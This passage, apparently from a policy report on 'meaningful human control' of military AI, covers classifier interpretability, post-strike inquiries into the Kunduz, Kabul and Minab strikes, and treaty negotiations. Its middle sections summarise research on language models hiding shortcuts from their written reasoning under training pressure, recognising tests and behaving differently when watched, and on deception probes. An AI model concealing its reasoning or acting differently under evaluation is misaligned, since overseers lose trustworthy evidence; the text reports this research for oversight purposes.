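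Accuracy alone would not have revealed this. Shaya also tried a network that other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. Its accuracy was within a point of the first network's on whole images, but 4 to 6 points higher when the vehicle was missing.

Another of Shaya's experiments closely resembles the farmer's case. For a few vehicle types, the training images lacked the viewing angle used in the test, and the nearest angle available was 45° away. The network recognised those types 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no type had images from the test angle, and it assigned most of their images to types it had seen from that angle. An army that has photographed enemy rocket lorries from every side, but farm lorries from only a few, may build a classifier that tends to mistake farm lorries for rocket lorries, which is the more dangerous error.

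Sometimes the cause of an error lies in the training data rather than the misread image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier that had learned to rely on a red patch planted in its training pictures, and that mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. A heatmap of the misclassified picture mostly highlighted the sheep. The patch became apparent only when the researchers traced the error to the training images that had influenced it most. Investigators of the lorry strike would therefore also need the training data, which a contractor may own.

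### Probes and features

Suppose the army also uses a language model to summarise patrol reports and intercepted calls for the officer. Researchers can record the model's internal activity while it handles examples of two known kinds, such as honest and deceptive answers, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart. A probe could pick out summaries for a person to check against the original reports.

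Probes work very well on data like their training data but are much less reliable on unfamiliar data. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five deception probes scored a perfect AUROC of 1.000 on the kind of data they were trained on. On two unfamiliar sets combined, the best of the five scored 0.722. Probes may work better on larger models, since another team's probe on a larger model scored 0.964 on the set where the best of these five scored 0.706. A deception probe would also miss a more ordinary failure, such as a model accurately repeating a patrol's mistaken report.

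Sparse autoencoders don't require researchers to choose a concept in advance. They break a model's internal activity into thousands of "features", only a few of which are active at once, and researchers then try to work out what each feature stands for. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four designs on artificial activity built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version of the test, three designs recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%, although all four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activity.

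The features the autoencoders recovered were almost all common ones. That is a serious limit for military use, because the cases that most need care, such as a soldier trying to surrender, are rare. On real language models, autoencoders with some parts frozen at random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. An army shouldn't approve a model just because it has a readable list of the model's features.

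### A model's written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps are the easiest kind of evidence for an officer or investigator to use. If the chain of thought behind a summary includes "the second patrol saw only pipes, but the commander expects rockets", a reader can see at once that the commander's expectations may have influenced the summary.

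Researchers test whether such reasoning is faithful by planting a hint in a question. If the hint changes the answer, faithful reasoning should mention it. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 open models this way in 41,832 runs. Depending on the model, they acknowledged the hints that had influenced them 39.7% to 89.9% of the time. The rate was 53.9% for hints that appealed to what the user believed. An order that reveals what the commander hopes to find gives this kind of hint. The questions were multiple-choice, though, and the rates depend a good deal on what researchers count as an acknowledgement.

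*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared models' reasoning with their final answers. A monitor that read only the answer would miss 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning mentioned the influence of a misleading hint. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint had an influence, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned it. An army that stores only the finished summaries therefore discards much of the evidence, but even a record that includes all the reasoning will have gaps.

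Training can widen those gaps. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Talk of shortcuts fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Talk of shortcuts stayed about the same in a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, so the penalty is the likely cause.

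The run was not part of any production model. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) also cites a broad 2025 evaluation by Guan and colleagues, which found the reasoning of leading models fairly easy to monitor. Written reasoning is worth reading and keeping, but a ministry that trains a model until its explanations satisfy reviewers may get explanations that leave out what reviewers would object to.

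### Tests that a model can recognise

Language models can also often tell a test from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 transcripts and asked which came from evaluations. The models scored AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best within each of the three commercial families. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will overstate how well it behaves in real use. A model could well recognise an army's trials from details such as an invented country, tidy reports and an exercise name at the top of each page.

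Asking a model whether it has recognised a test, or reading its output, will not reliably reveal the answer. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that probes could use the internal activity of six open models to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 for each model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of this distinction, and the correlation between the internal signal and the output stayed below 0.19.

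It is less clear how much recognising a test changes what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention being tested. But a speaker in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* described an experiment where suppressing an internal feature for fake or suspicious content made a model mention tests less and misbehave more. He said questions of causality remained.

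Apollo Research withheld a verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 because the model mentioned being tested so often, according to Anthropic's account, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Apollo found no egregious misalignment but thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments.

Interpretability may partly remedy the problem of models behaving differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes work by Tim Hua and others, who trained a model to do this and then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users. Unlike these researchers, however, an army would not know what had been trained into the model.

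### From language models to image classifiers

Findings about written reasoning don't apply to an ordinary image classifier, because it doesn't produce any. They become relevant if a system combines images with a language model that explains them. Probes and sparse autoencoders can also work on an image network's internal activity, but the scores above come from language models and don't predict how well these methods would work on radar images. The heatmap studies used image networks, so they are more directly relevant to the drone, although X-rays and pictures of pets are very different from images of lorries.

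There is no reason to think that a simple classifier represents that it is being tested. It can still do well on a test range for reasons that don't hold in war; Shaya's networks failed when the ground changed. Testers can deal with a classifier's dependence on the range by varying the ground and masking the vehicle. For a language model, they also have to make the trial hard to distinguish from real work, or look for internal signs that the model has told the two apart.

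### Does understanding make case-by-case judgement unnecessary?

Someone who holds the testing reading might accept all these limits as temporary and argue that people who fully understand a system have in effect judged every case in advance. Davidovic notes growing agreement that people can exercise judgement before deployment. The argument here is stronger, since it implies that enough judgement before deployment would leave nothing to judge afterwards.

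Engineers who understood the drone's classifier perfectly could predict its label for any image. They could also state its rule, which might be to label as a rocket lorry any flatbed with four or more parallel tubes of a certain length. They still wouldn't know whether the next lorry on the road was carrying rockets or pipes, because that is a fact about the lorry. Understanding the classifier also wouldn't reveal that the lorry's crew was surrendering if the radar couldn't show it.

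Full understanding of the system could replace judgement of each target if the sensor can detect whatever makes the target lawful, that won't change before the strike, and someone has kept anything else that looks the same out of the area. A ship's defence against missiles over open sea comes close to meeting these conditions, and a strike on a rocket lorry on a closed military road might. A strike on a man in a car does not, because whether he is a lawful target depends on what he is doing and why.

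Understanding a classifier better can also show which of its decisions a person needs to check. If engineers discover that it confuses pipes with rockets, the army can send every lorry carrying tubes to an officer who has live video, and spend less of its reviewers' time on tanks. Using interpretability to direct review is more realistic than using it to abolish review, and even a partial explanation is enough if experiments on altered images have confirmed it.

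### People are opaque too

Defenders of autonomous weapons often object that this holds machines to a standard nobody applies to soldiers. No one can inspect an officer's brain, and officers may sincerely give reasons that had little to do with their decisions. The crew of the Vincennes reported a fighter while their consoles showed a climbing aircraft that was not transmitting a fighter's transponder code.

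The objection succeeds against anyone who demands a complete account of a machine's inner causes before allowing its use, but it doesn't show that a machine's stated reasons deserve the same trust as an officer's. An officer who tells colleagues "I never approve a strike on phone data alone" has made a commitment, and they can object if he breaks it. He can find out more when questioned, and he can be punished. People also know from long experience how other people fail. They expect a tired officer to miss things, but few would have guessed that a vehicle classifier depends on the grass. And if 500 drones run the same software, they may all misread the same kind of lorry on the same day, whereas 500 officers probably wouldn't all make the same mistake.

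Pressure can also make the reasons people give unreliable. An officer whose superiors punish every recorded doubt will learn to leave doubts out of the log, much as the model in Google's run learned to leave out its shortcuts.

Investigators can sometimes test a classifier in ways they can't test an officer. They can't make the officer forget how the strike turned out before he looks at the screen again. But if they have kept the image and the exact software, they can run the classifier on the farmer's lorry a thousand times, varying the pipes, the ground or the angle, to find out which changes would have altered the label.

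## Control as investigation after a strike

Rerunning a classifier on the saved image from a strike that killed a farmer may protect other farmers, but it comes too late for that one. If control includes investigation after a strike, this still counts as control over the whole series of strikes, though not over any single one, because investigators can use what they learn to prevent similar errors later.

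Larry Lewis, who has advised the US State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, comes close to this view. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes him as saying that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides. Lewis adds that an army can't say whether its AI tools make things better or worse if it doesn't assess the effects of the operations that use them.

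This reading combines three claims. Investigation deters misconduct, because people who expect an inquiry take more care. It corrects the system, because an inquiry finds the cause of a wrong strike and someone removes it. It also makes someone answerable to the victims and the public. Any of these can hold without the others. For example, an army may repair a faulty database without telling anyone, or a court may jail an officer whose successor keeps using the same database.

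The prospect of an investigation can deter only people who have a choice. An officer who skips a check to finish early might do it if he expected to be questioned about it. The Patriot crew believed that a missile was coming at them, so the prospect of an inquiry could have had little effect on their decision. Fear of an inquiry might do more to restrain a commander who sets a daily quota of approvals, provided that inquiries examine decisions made at that level.

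### Reviews, inquiries and prosecutions

In an after-action review, a unit meets soon after an operation to discuss what it meant to do, what happened, why, and what it should do differently. The US Army developed the method for training in the 1970s. A review can take an hour, and it works only if soldiers can openly criticise their superiors' orders.

In an administrative inquiry, a commander appoints an officer to take statements, collect documents and report on what went wrong. The officer can recommend reprimands, dismissals from command or new procedures, but can't send anyone to prison. Such inquiries usually take weeks or months. Their weak point is that the commander who appoints the officer may have approved the procedures that failed.

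Criminal investigators ask whether a particular person committed a particular crime, which a prosecutor must later prove beyond reasonable doubt. Suspects may refuse to answer questions. That protects them, but it also means that an operator who was misled by the information on his screen has good reason to keep quiet, even though he knows most about how it happened.

Efforts to correct what went wrong and efforts to punish those responsible can interfere with each other. After a serious crash, the US Air Force runs two investigations. A safety board can promise witnesses that commanders won't use their statements to discipline them, while a separate board gathers evidence for legal and public use. An army could also run two separate investigations after a wrong strike.

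The legal duty to investigate is narrower than this reading of "meaningful human control" requires. The Geneva Conventions oblige states to search for people suspected of the gravest violations, bring them before a court and suppress other breaches. The ICRC also holds that customary law, which binds every state, requires states to investigate war crimes allegedly committed by their own forces. The Geneva Centre, a human rights organisation, says in its statement *Urgent Debate on the Protection of Children and Education Institutions* (2026) that the state that carried out an attack must investigate it promptly, thoroughly and impartially.

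Under the law of armed conflict, a suspected crime triggers the duty to investigate, but a civilian death alone does not, because an attack that kills civilians may be lawful. The headquarters with 1,000 recommendations could therefore make 100 wrong strikes a day, treat each as an honest mistake and open no criminal investigation. Orenstein (2026) argues in *When Intelligence Fails* that the law also demands learning from such a strike, reforming and preventing the next failure. Correcting errors requires something like this broader demand, because honest mistakes are the most likely to recur.

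### The records an inquiry needs

To find out why an AI-assisted strike went wrong, investigators need at least these records:

- the exact version of the model and its settings;
- the inputs and their dates, which show whether the software misread good data or correctly read bad data;
- the outputs as the officer saw them, including any warnings, because nobody can ignore an alert that never appeared;
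- the time each person spent on the file, and how many other files they handled on that shift;
- the name of whoever approved the strike, and of anyone else who had the power to stop it.

If the strike on the farmer's lorry rested on a clear image of pipes, the classifier was at fault and engineers should retrain it. But if an old record described his farm as a rocket depot, the classifier may have worked perfectly, and retraining it would change nothing. If the screen showed the record's age and the officer approved the file in four seconds, his three-hundredth that night, the remedy may be to change the rota.

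The headquarters has to keep these records for all 1,000 recommendations, since nobody knows at the time which ones investigators will need to examine. It also has to keep the files on recommendations that officers refused. Without them, investigators can't tell an officer who weighs cases from one who has approved every recommendation.

### The responsibility gap

An inquiry may have perfect records and still find nobody to blame. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know how it will behave and can control it. A machine that keeps learning in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. Matthias thought it unjust to blame either of them.

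Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmer can say he warned the buyers that it might make unexpected choices, and the commander can say he didn't pick the target. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for a commander to control but aren't responsible enough to take the blame. He held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using these weapons is unethical.

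The obvious reply is that releasing something unpredictable is itself a choice. A man who lets a tiger loose in a market doesn't choose whom it bites, but few people would excuse him. This is a good reason to blame a commander who fields a weapon he knows he can't predict. It is a weaker reason if the risk was small and he had good reason to take it, because then he did nothing wrong, even though the weapon killed a family. An ordinary missile can also kill people without anyone being to blame, for example when a fin jams, but few people conclude that all missiles are unethical.

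With a decision-support system, a person always approved the strike, but it is difficult to prove that this person had a guilty mind. An officer who orders an attack on a farmer because the system labelled the target "rocket lorry" intends to destroy a rocket lorry. The statute of the International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge, and an honest mistake of fact can rule them out. Some courts accept recklessness, which means consciously running a serious and unjustified risk, as the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did for attacks on civilians.

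Even recklessness is hard to prove when the officer relied on a machine with a good record. The prosecutor's best evidence would be a warning that the officer saw and dismissed, which is why the log of alerts is so important.

It may be easier to prove what a commander knew. A commander who has been told that a tenth of the recommendations are wrong, and who orders his staff to approve all 1,000, knows that about 100 strikes will hit the wrong target, though not which ones. The First Additional Protocol requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but it gives no percentage. A prosecutor would have proof of who made the decision and what he knew, but no settled rule on whether a 10% chance of error is too much.

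Lawyers often answer the claim that nobody can be held responsible by pointing to command responsibility, under which superiors are guilty if they knew or should have known of their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is much easier to prove than intent. But the doctrine applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. An officer's honest mistake is not a crime, and the software is not a subordinate and can't commit one. Command responsibility therefore covers a unit that abused the system better than a unit in which everybody trusted it. National law can go further. American military law punishes negligent dereliction of duty, so a prosecutor could charge an officer who skipped a required check without having to show that the officer meant any harm.

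The second reply is that a state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces and owes compensation for their violations, whether or not any individual is guilty. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states should also be liable for serious violations by autonomous weapons when no person acted wilfully. This would give victims' families a finding of liability and some compensation. It would do less to deter a colonel who pays nothing himself, and few courts have the power to make a state pay.

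### Whether accountability needs control first

Campaigners object that the investigation reading reverses the order of control and accountability. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), which the coalition delivered at the March session in Geneva, asserts that meaningful accountability "can only be possible if there is meaningful human control". If that is right, the reading is circular, because it relies on accountability to provide the control that accountability requires.

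The premise is plausible for blame, because it is unfair to blame people for what they could neither foresee nor prevent. But people can be to blame without having had control at the last moment. A drunk driver may be helpless when the car leaves the road, but he chose to drink and then to drive. Similarly, an inquiry may blame a commander for switching a weapon on in the wrong place. To do so fairly, it has to show that he knew, or could have known, how the weapon behaves or who was in the area. The testing and informed-judgement readings depend on the same knowledge.

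Compensation doesn't need control in this sense. In 1868 the House of Lords made an English mill owner pay when water from his new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, although he had not been careless himself. Correction doesn't need it either, since air-accident investigators can learn from a crash that nobody on board could have prevented.

So the campaigners' premise refutes a ministry that offers blame as a substitute for control. A ministry that gives an officer 86 seconds per file and promises to court-martial him for mistakes can punish him, but he is still not in control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. But the premise does not refute the claim that an army can control later strikes by learning from earlier ones, which depends on what inquiries find and how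 soon somebody acts on it.

### Kunduz and Kabul

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) compares the Minab school strike with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan. The United States called one a "tragic incident" and the other a "tragic mistake".

On 3 October 2015 an American gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz for about half an hour and killed at least 42 people. According to the military's inquiry, the crew were looking for a building a few hundred metres away that the Taliban had seized. The coordinates led them to an open field, so they chose a large building nearby that seemed to fit the description. The hospital was on the military's no-strike list, but the crew had taken off in a hurry without that information. About a minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, which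 had the list, but nobody there noticed that the coordinates matched a site on it.

On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, analysts watched an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi for about eight hours and decided that he was loading explosives into his car. The containers he loaded probably held water. The strike killed him and nine others, seven of them children. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called it "righteous". The New York Times then published evidence that Ahmadi was innocent, and a week later Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the region, admitted the mistake. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, found errors compounded by confirmation bias and poor communication, but no violation of the law. He recommended assigning someone to challenge the strike team's assumptions.

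| | Kunduz, 2015 | Kabul, 2021 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause found | wrong building; nobody matched its coordinates to the no-strike list | misread behaviour, confirmation bias, poor communication | reportedly an outdated record, old imagery and overreliance on AI |
| Official findings announced | after 53 days | after 66 days | none after 271 days (26 November) |
| Publication | redacted report after 209 days | oral summary; redacted papers from an earlier inquiry in 2023, after a newspaper sued | none |
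| Consequences | 16 people disciplined, no criminal charges | nobody disciplined | not known |

The Kunduz penalties included removal from command and letters of reprimand. The general who announced them said that the strike was not a war crime because it was unintentional. An officer who studied these two cases would expect to lose his command at worst, and perhaps to face no penalty, so the cases are a weak deterrent. They also drew attention that most strikes don't get, because a well-known charity ran the hospital and a large newspaper investigated the strike on the car.

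### Minab and the war in Iran

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The local prosecutor's final count is 156 dead, including 120 pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Other counts are higher.

O'Connor reports that the campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The first day matched the pace of the hypothetical headquarters, but the month averaged about 430 targets a day. The share of wrong targets is not public. The forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how the system combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture, then suggested which unit should strike each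 target and with which munitions.

By 11 March, investigators had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026). Crust News reports that the strike coordinates came from a Defense Intelligence Agency database. The database still listed the school as part of the Revolutionary Guard compound next door, although a wall had separated the two for a decade.

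Accounts of the AI's role differ. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people, and says the early speculation about AI was wrong. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely did what they were programmed to do and that the people using them may not have been able to keep up. But according to Crust News, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry lists overreliance on AI among the causes. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that such systems amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make judgements, though AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence.

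These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Somebody failed to correct the record long before the war. It is still unclear whether the software, or the pace it allowed, kept people from noticing. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note saying that the site was a school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for "expediency", although the targeting platform had built-in alerts. If so, officials overrode the platform's correct alerts rather than simply deferring to it. A log of which alerts appeared for this target and who dismissed them would settle more than further argument about whether to blame AI.

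The investigators seem to have worked much faster than their superiors. They sent their findings to Central Command in April, an American official told CNN. The official said the later delay was because the failures went back years and needed further investigation. In May the head of Central Command said the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In June senators tried to withhold the defence secretary's travel money until he handed over the report, according to the Associated Press' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). Bloomberg reported in October that the report had been nearly finished for months, and that the secretary's advisers wanted to hold it until after the elections of 3 November. The Pentagon had still not released it on 26 November.

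The delay affects the three claims differently. The Pentagon could have corrected its database in April without telling anyone, and outsiders can't know whether it did. But it can't answer to the families with a report they aren't allowed to read. There is also some reason to doubt that it corrected the database. Michigan Public (2026) reports that, before the war, the defence secretary had drastically cut back a Pentagon office that Congress had created to prevent accidental strikes on civilians.

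In September a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes its reasoning that the United States meant to hit that building, and that its failure to learn that it was a school went "beyond mere negligence" and amounted to recklessness. A finding of recklessness avoids the problem of the honest mistake, but the mission attributes the recklessness to "the US", and a criminal court would have to prove it of a named person. The State Department said the report was not credible. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects the legal reasoning, and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks that the mission could have made a more convincing case. Some of this disagreement would remain after full disclosure. Trumbull (2026),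 in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that this body of law is not suited to giving the public the quick clarity it wants after civilians die. But who saw which warning is a question of fact, and the Pentagon probably has the answer.

### What a month's delay costs

Correction has a deadline that blame does not. Suppose the headquarters makes 100 wrong strikes a day, and an inquiry that opens on the first day ends in a fix. Then

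wrong strikes prevented = 100 × share of errors the fix removes × days of the campaign left after the fix.

If the campaign lasts five days and the inquiry takes 30, all 500 wrong strikes happen before the inquiry ends, so it corrects nothing in that campaign, however good it is. The table assumes a fix that removes every error.

| Days until the fix | Five-day campaign: wrong strikes made / prevented | 90-day campaign: wrong strikes made / prevented |
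|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 / 400 | 100 / 8,900 |
| 3 | 300 / 200 | 300 / 8,700 |
| 30 | 500 / 0 | 3,000 / 6,000 |

Real inquiries have been slow by this standard. The last American troops left Kabul the day after the strike on Ahmadi's car, so Said's recommendations came too late for that operation. In Iran, American and Israeli forces had struck 13,000 targets before the formal findings reached Central Command, though the preliminary finding in March could have prompted an earlier fix.

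A slow inquiry gives no one control over what happens during the five days, but it can still help a court convict an officer years later. It can also lead the army to correct a database, which helps in the next war if the army still uses it.

A headquarters that wanted control during the campaign would have to review its strikes the same night, but it could review just a sample. A random sample of 50 of the first day's 1,000 strikes would include about five wrong ones on average, and almost certainly at least one. If each review took one officer eight hours, 50 officers could finish the sample in one shift.

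They would only need to know what the wrong strikes had in common, not who was to blame. Suppose four of the five relied on records more than a year old, and that such records account for 200 of the 1,000 daily targets and 80 of the 100 daily errors. If the headquarters suspended strikes based on these records for the remaining four days, it would prevent 320 wrong strikes and give up 480 legitimate ones, or fewer if staff re-verified some of the records in the meantime. A commander might still decide to continue those strikes, but the investigation would have given him the option of suspending them.

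The arithmetic holds only if reviewers can recognise a wrong strike. The bombing of a school may be obvious within hours, because parents and journalists go there, but a dead man whom the software wrongly labelled a fighter may be recorded as one permanently. Reviewers also need a source that the planners did not use. If reviewers had checked the Minab strike against the planners' database, they would have recorded a hit on a Revolutionary Guard compound.

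## How treaty drafts, directives and contracts use the phrase

The Geneva negotiators' most detailed account of human control is the rolling text, the working draft that the Group of Governmental Experts revised from 2024 to 2026. It contains duties that fit each of the three readings (informed judgement, testing and investigation), though the negotiators haven't gone as far as asking armies to review a sample of their strikes every night. The text doesn't settle whether a state that fulfils one of these duties may neglect the others.

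### The December 2025 draft, clause by clause

The 18 December 2025 version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) has five parts called "boxes". (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems.) Box I describes the weapons covered. Box II affirms that the law of armed conflict applies to them and binds states and people, not machines. Boxes III to V contain most of the duties that bear on human control.

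| Duty | Box | Reading it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| A human in a responsible chain of command assesses the legal obligations | III | informed judgement |
| Those responsible can anticipate and control the effects, with limits on targets, time, area and number of engagements | III | testing |
| The system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters | III | testing |
| Someone can switch the weapon off in time, or it disables itself | III | informed judgement if a person watches; testing if a timer does it |
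| The weapon stays within a perimeter and attacks only military objects | III | testing |
| Lawyers review the weapon, and states review significant changes to it | IV | testing |
| The military tests it in realistic conditions and trains its users | IV | testing |
| States reduce automation bias | IV | informed judgement |
| Interfaces are understandable | V | informed judgement |
| Individuals are accountable, and states investigate and act on incidents | V | investigation |

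The duty of legal assessment supports the informed-judgement reading less than it seems to. The assessment concerns the effects of the weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets. An officer could make it once, before sending a drone into a valley, without seeing any of the possible targets. The draft could hardly require an officer to assess each target, because it covers only weapons that select and engage targets without an operator's intervention.

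For the same reason, the draft leaves out decision-support systems. It does not cover the headquarters with 1,000 recommendations a day, because a person formally makes each decision there. Most of what reporters described in Gaza is also outside its scope. The clause on automation bias would be most useful in these cases.

The draft also gives some duties more force than others. It prohibits using an autonomous weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires, which is close to the core of the testing reading. States "must" have effective ways to investigate possible violations, but only "should" ensure human judgement and control through the measures in Box III. The draft also uses "should" for the testing duties in Box IV, which Stop Killer Robots (2026) wanted to become the basis for legal rules. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal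 Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that the draft called for human control without prohibiting systems that inherently lack it.

The draft requires investigation only of incidents that may involve violations of the law of armed conflict, so the duty may not cover honest mistakes. "Appropriate action" could include correcting the software, but the draft doesn't require that. It also doesn't require anyone to keep the records that investigators would need.

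### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

The December draft does not use the word "meaningful". Its central requirement is "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states need to comply with international law. The amount of control can therefore vary with the weapon and its surroundings. A missile defence system on the open sea might need little human attention once switched on, while a drone over a town might need a great deal.

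The new phrase may also allow the timing of control to vary. The Group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, raised this in questions for an informal consultation, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. He asked whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages targets, or whether states, by using the term "context-appropriate", accepted that people can sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects anything. If they accepted this, each state can apply the testing reading to one weapon and the informed-judgement reading to another under the same phrase.

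The change probably came more from the search for agreement than from a new theory of control. The United States has long opposed "meaningful human control" as a fixed threshold that ignores circumstances, and its own policy speaks of "human judgment". A phrase that includes judgement and varies with context partly addresses that objection. But in March 2026, the Lieber Institute reports, the American delegation still refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care".

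Campaigners reacted differently. Human Rights Watch was willing to use either phrase and cared more about a ban on systems that lack such control. Others regretted the change. A side event that UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed for September had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title. Article 36 had argued years earlier that any such adjective leaves states to define the control they want. That is also true of "context-appropriate", but "meaningful" at least suggests a minimum that applies everywhere.

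### The dispute over "control and human judgement"

In August 2026 the Chair suggested reversing the nouns, so that the text would call for "control and human judgement". *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026), an automatic transcript of a debate in the Group's last week, shows why the order mattered to delegates.

Israel supported changing the word order of "human judgement and control". In that phrase, "human" seems to cover both nouns, and Israel thought this invited people to read it as ongoing human control over the weapon's operation. Pakistan opposed the change, arguing that if only the judgement had to be human, a reader might conclude that a machine could control itself. Britain preferred the new order because it regards human mechanisms as only one part of the controls that an armed force needs. For example, a limit built into a drone's navigation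 software controls the drone without anyone watching.

The Chair's suggestion also let people exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the anticipated effects that the attack would be lawful. Suppose an officer establishes at noon that a valley contains no civilians and sends a drone to hunt rocket lorries there until dusk. At two o'clock, refugees start walking through the valley.

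Under the Chair's wording, the officer's determination at noon might be enough. Norway objected that it would not always be enough, because the law requires constant care and therefore a fresh assessment when circumstances change. Pakistan feared that a state could meet the requirement by making its determination in good faith, regardless of its ability to constrain the weapon afterwards.

Norway proposed that people must make the necessary judgements in the circumstances of use and remain able to act on them, including when they need to reassess. Under this proposal, the officer would need a way to learn about the refugees and call the drone off. The proposal fits the informed-judgement reading, although it doesn't require anyone to approve each lorry as a target.

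Israel wanted to delete the human determination and require only that the weapon's use comply with the law. In its view, the law prescribes an outcome and lets states choose how to reach it. People can exercise judgement through design, operating parameters, planning and the decision to activate a weapon. Israel's position comes close to the testing reading. It would allow the noon decision, but the requirement would not be met if the drone then struck the refugees unlawfully.

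Singapore doubted that the duty to give effect to human judgement "throughout the operation" was practicable. An air-defence system may have only seconds to respond, which is too little time for anyone to intervene meaningfully. Norway replied that if the law requires a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply the result to the system at that point. This is a good answer because it requires the officer with the drone to stay in contact for an afternoon but doesn't require a ship's crew to deliberate over each incoming missile.

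The ICRC took a position between these. It said the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. Because the requirement applies to a specific attack, a general test report alone would not satisfy it.

The readings can support each other, as with a limit on the number of engagements. The Chair's August suggestions had dropped an explicit limit of this kind, and Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted it back. Norway explained that the weapon would need some kind of reauthorisation after a set number of attacks. A limit that an army sets in advance would therefore require someone to exercise fresh judgement later.

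### What changed in September 2026

The Group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September, at the end of its session. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the draft the Chair circulated in July, and Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists the contents of that draft's paragraph 36. The comparison below is based on these two papers and on accounts of the adopted report.

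| Subject | December 2025 | July 2026 | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human role | context-appropriate human judgement and control | human judgement and control, with four groups of measures (paragraph 36) | control and human judgement, with measures |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | absent | required (paragraph 39(c)) | absent |
| Ethical considerations | included | included | absent |
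| Limits on making and transferring unlawful weapons | included | included | absent |

The paragraph numbers changed as the Chair cut and split provisions, so paragraph 36 of the July draft doesn't exactly match paragraph 36 of the final report.

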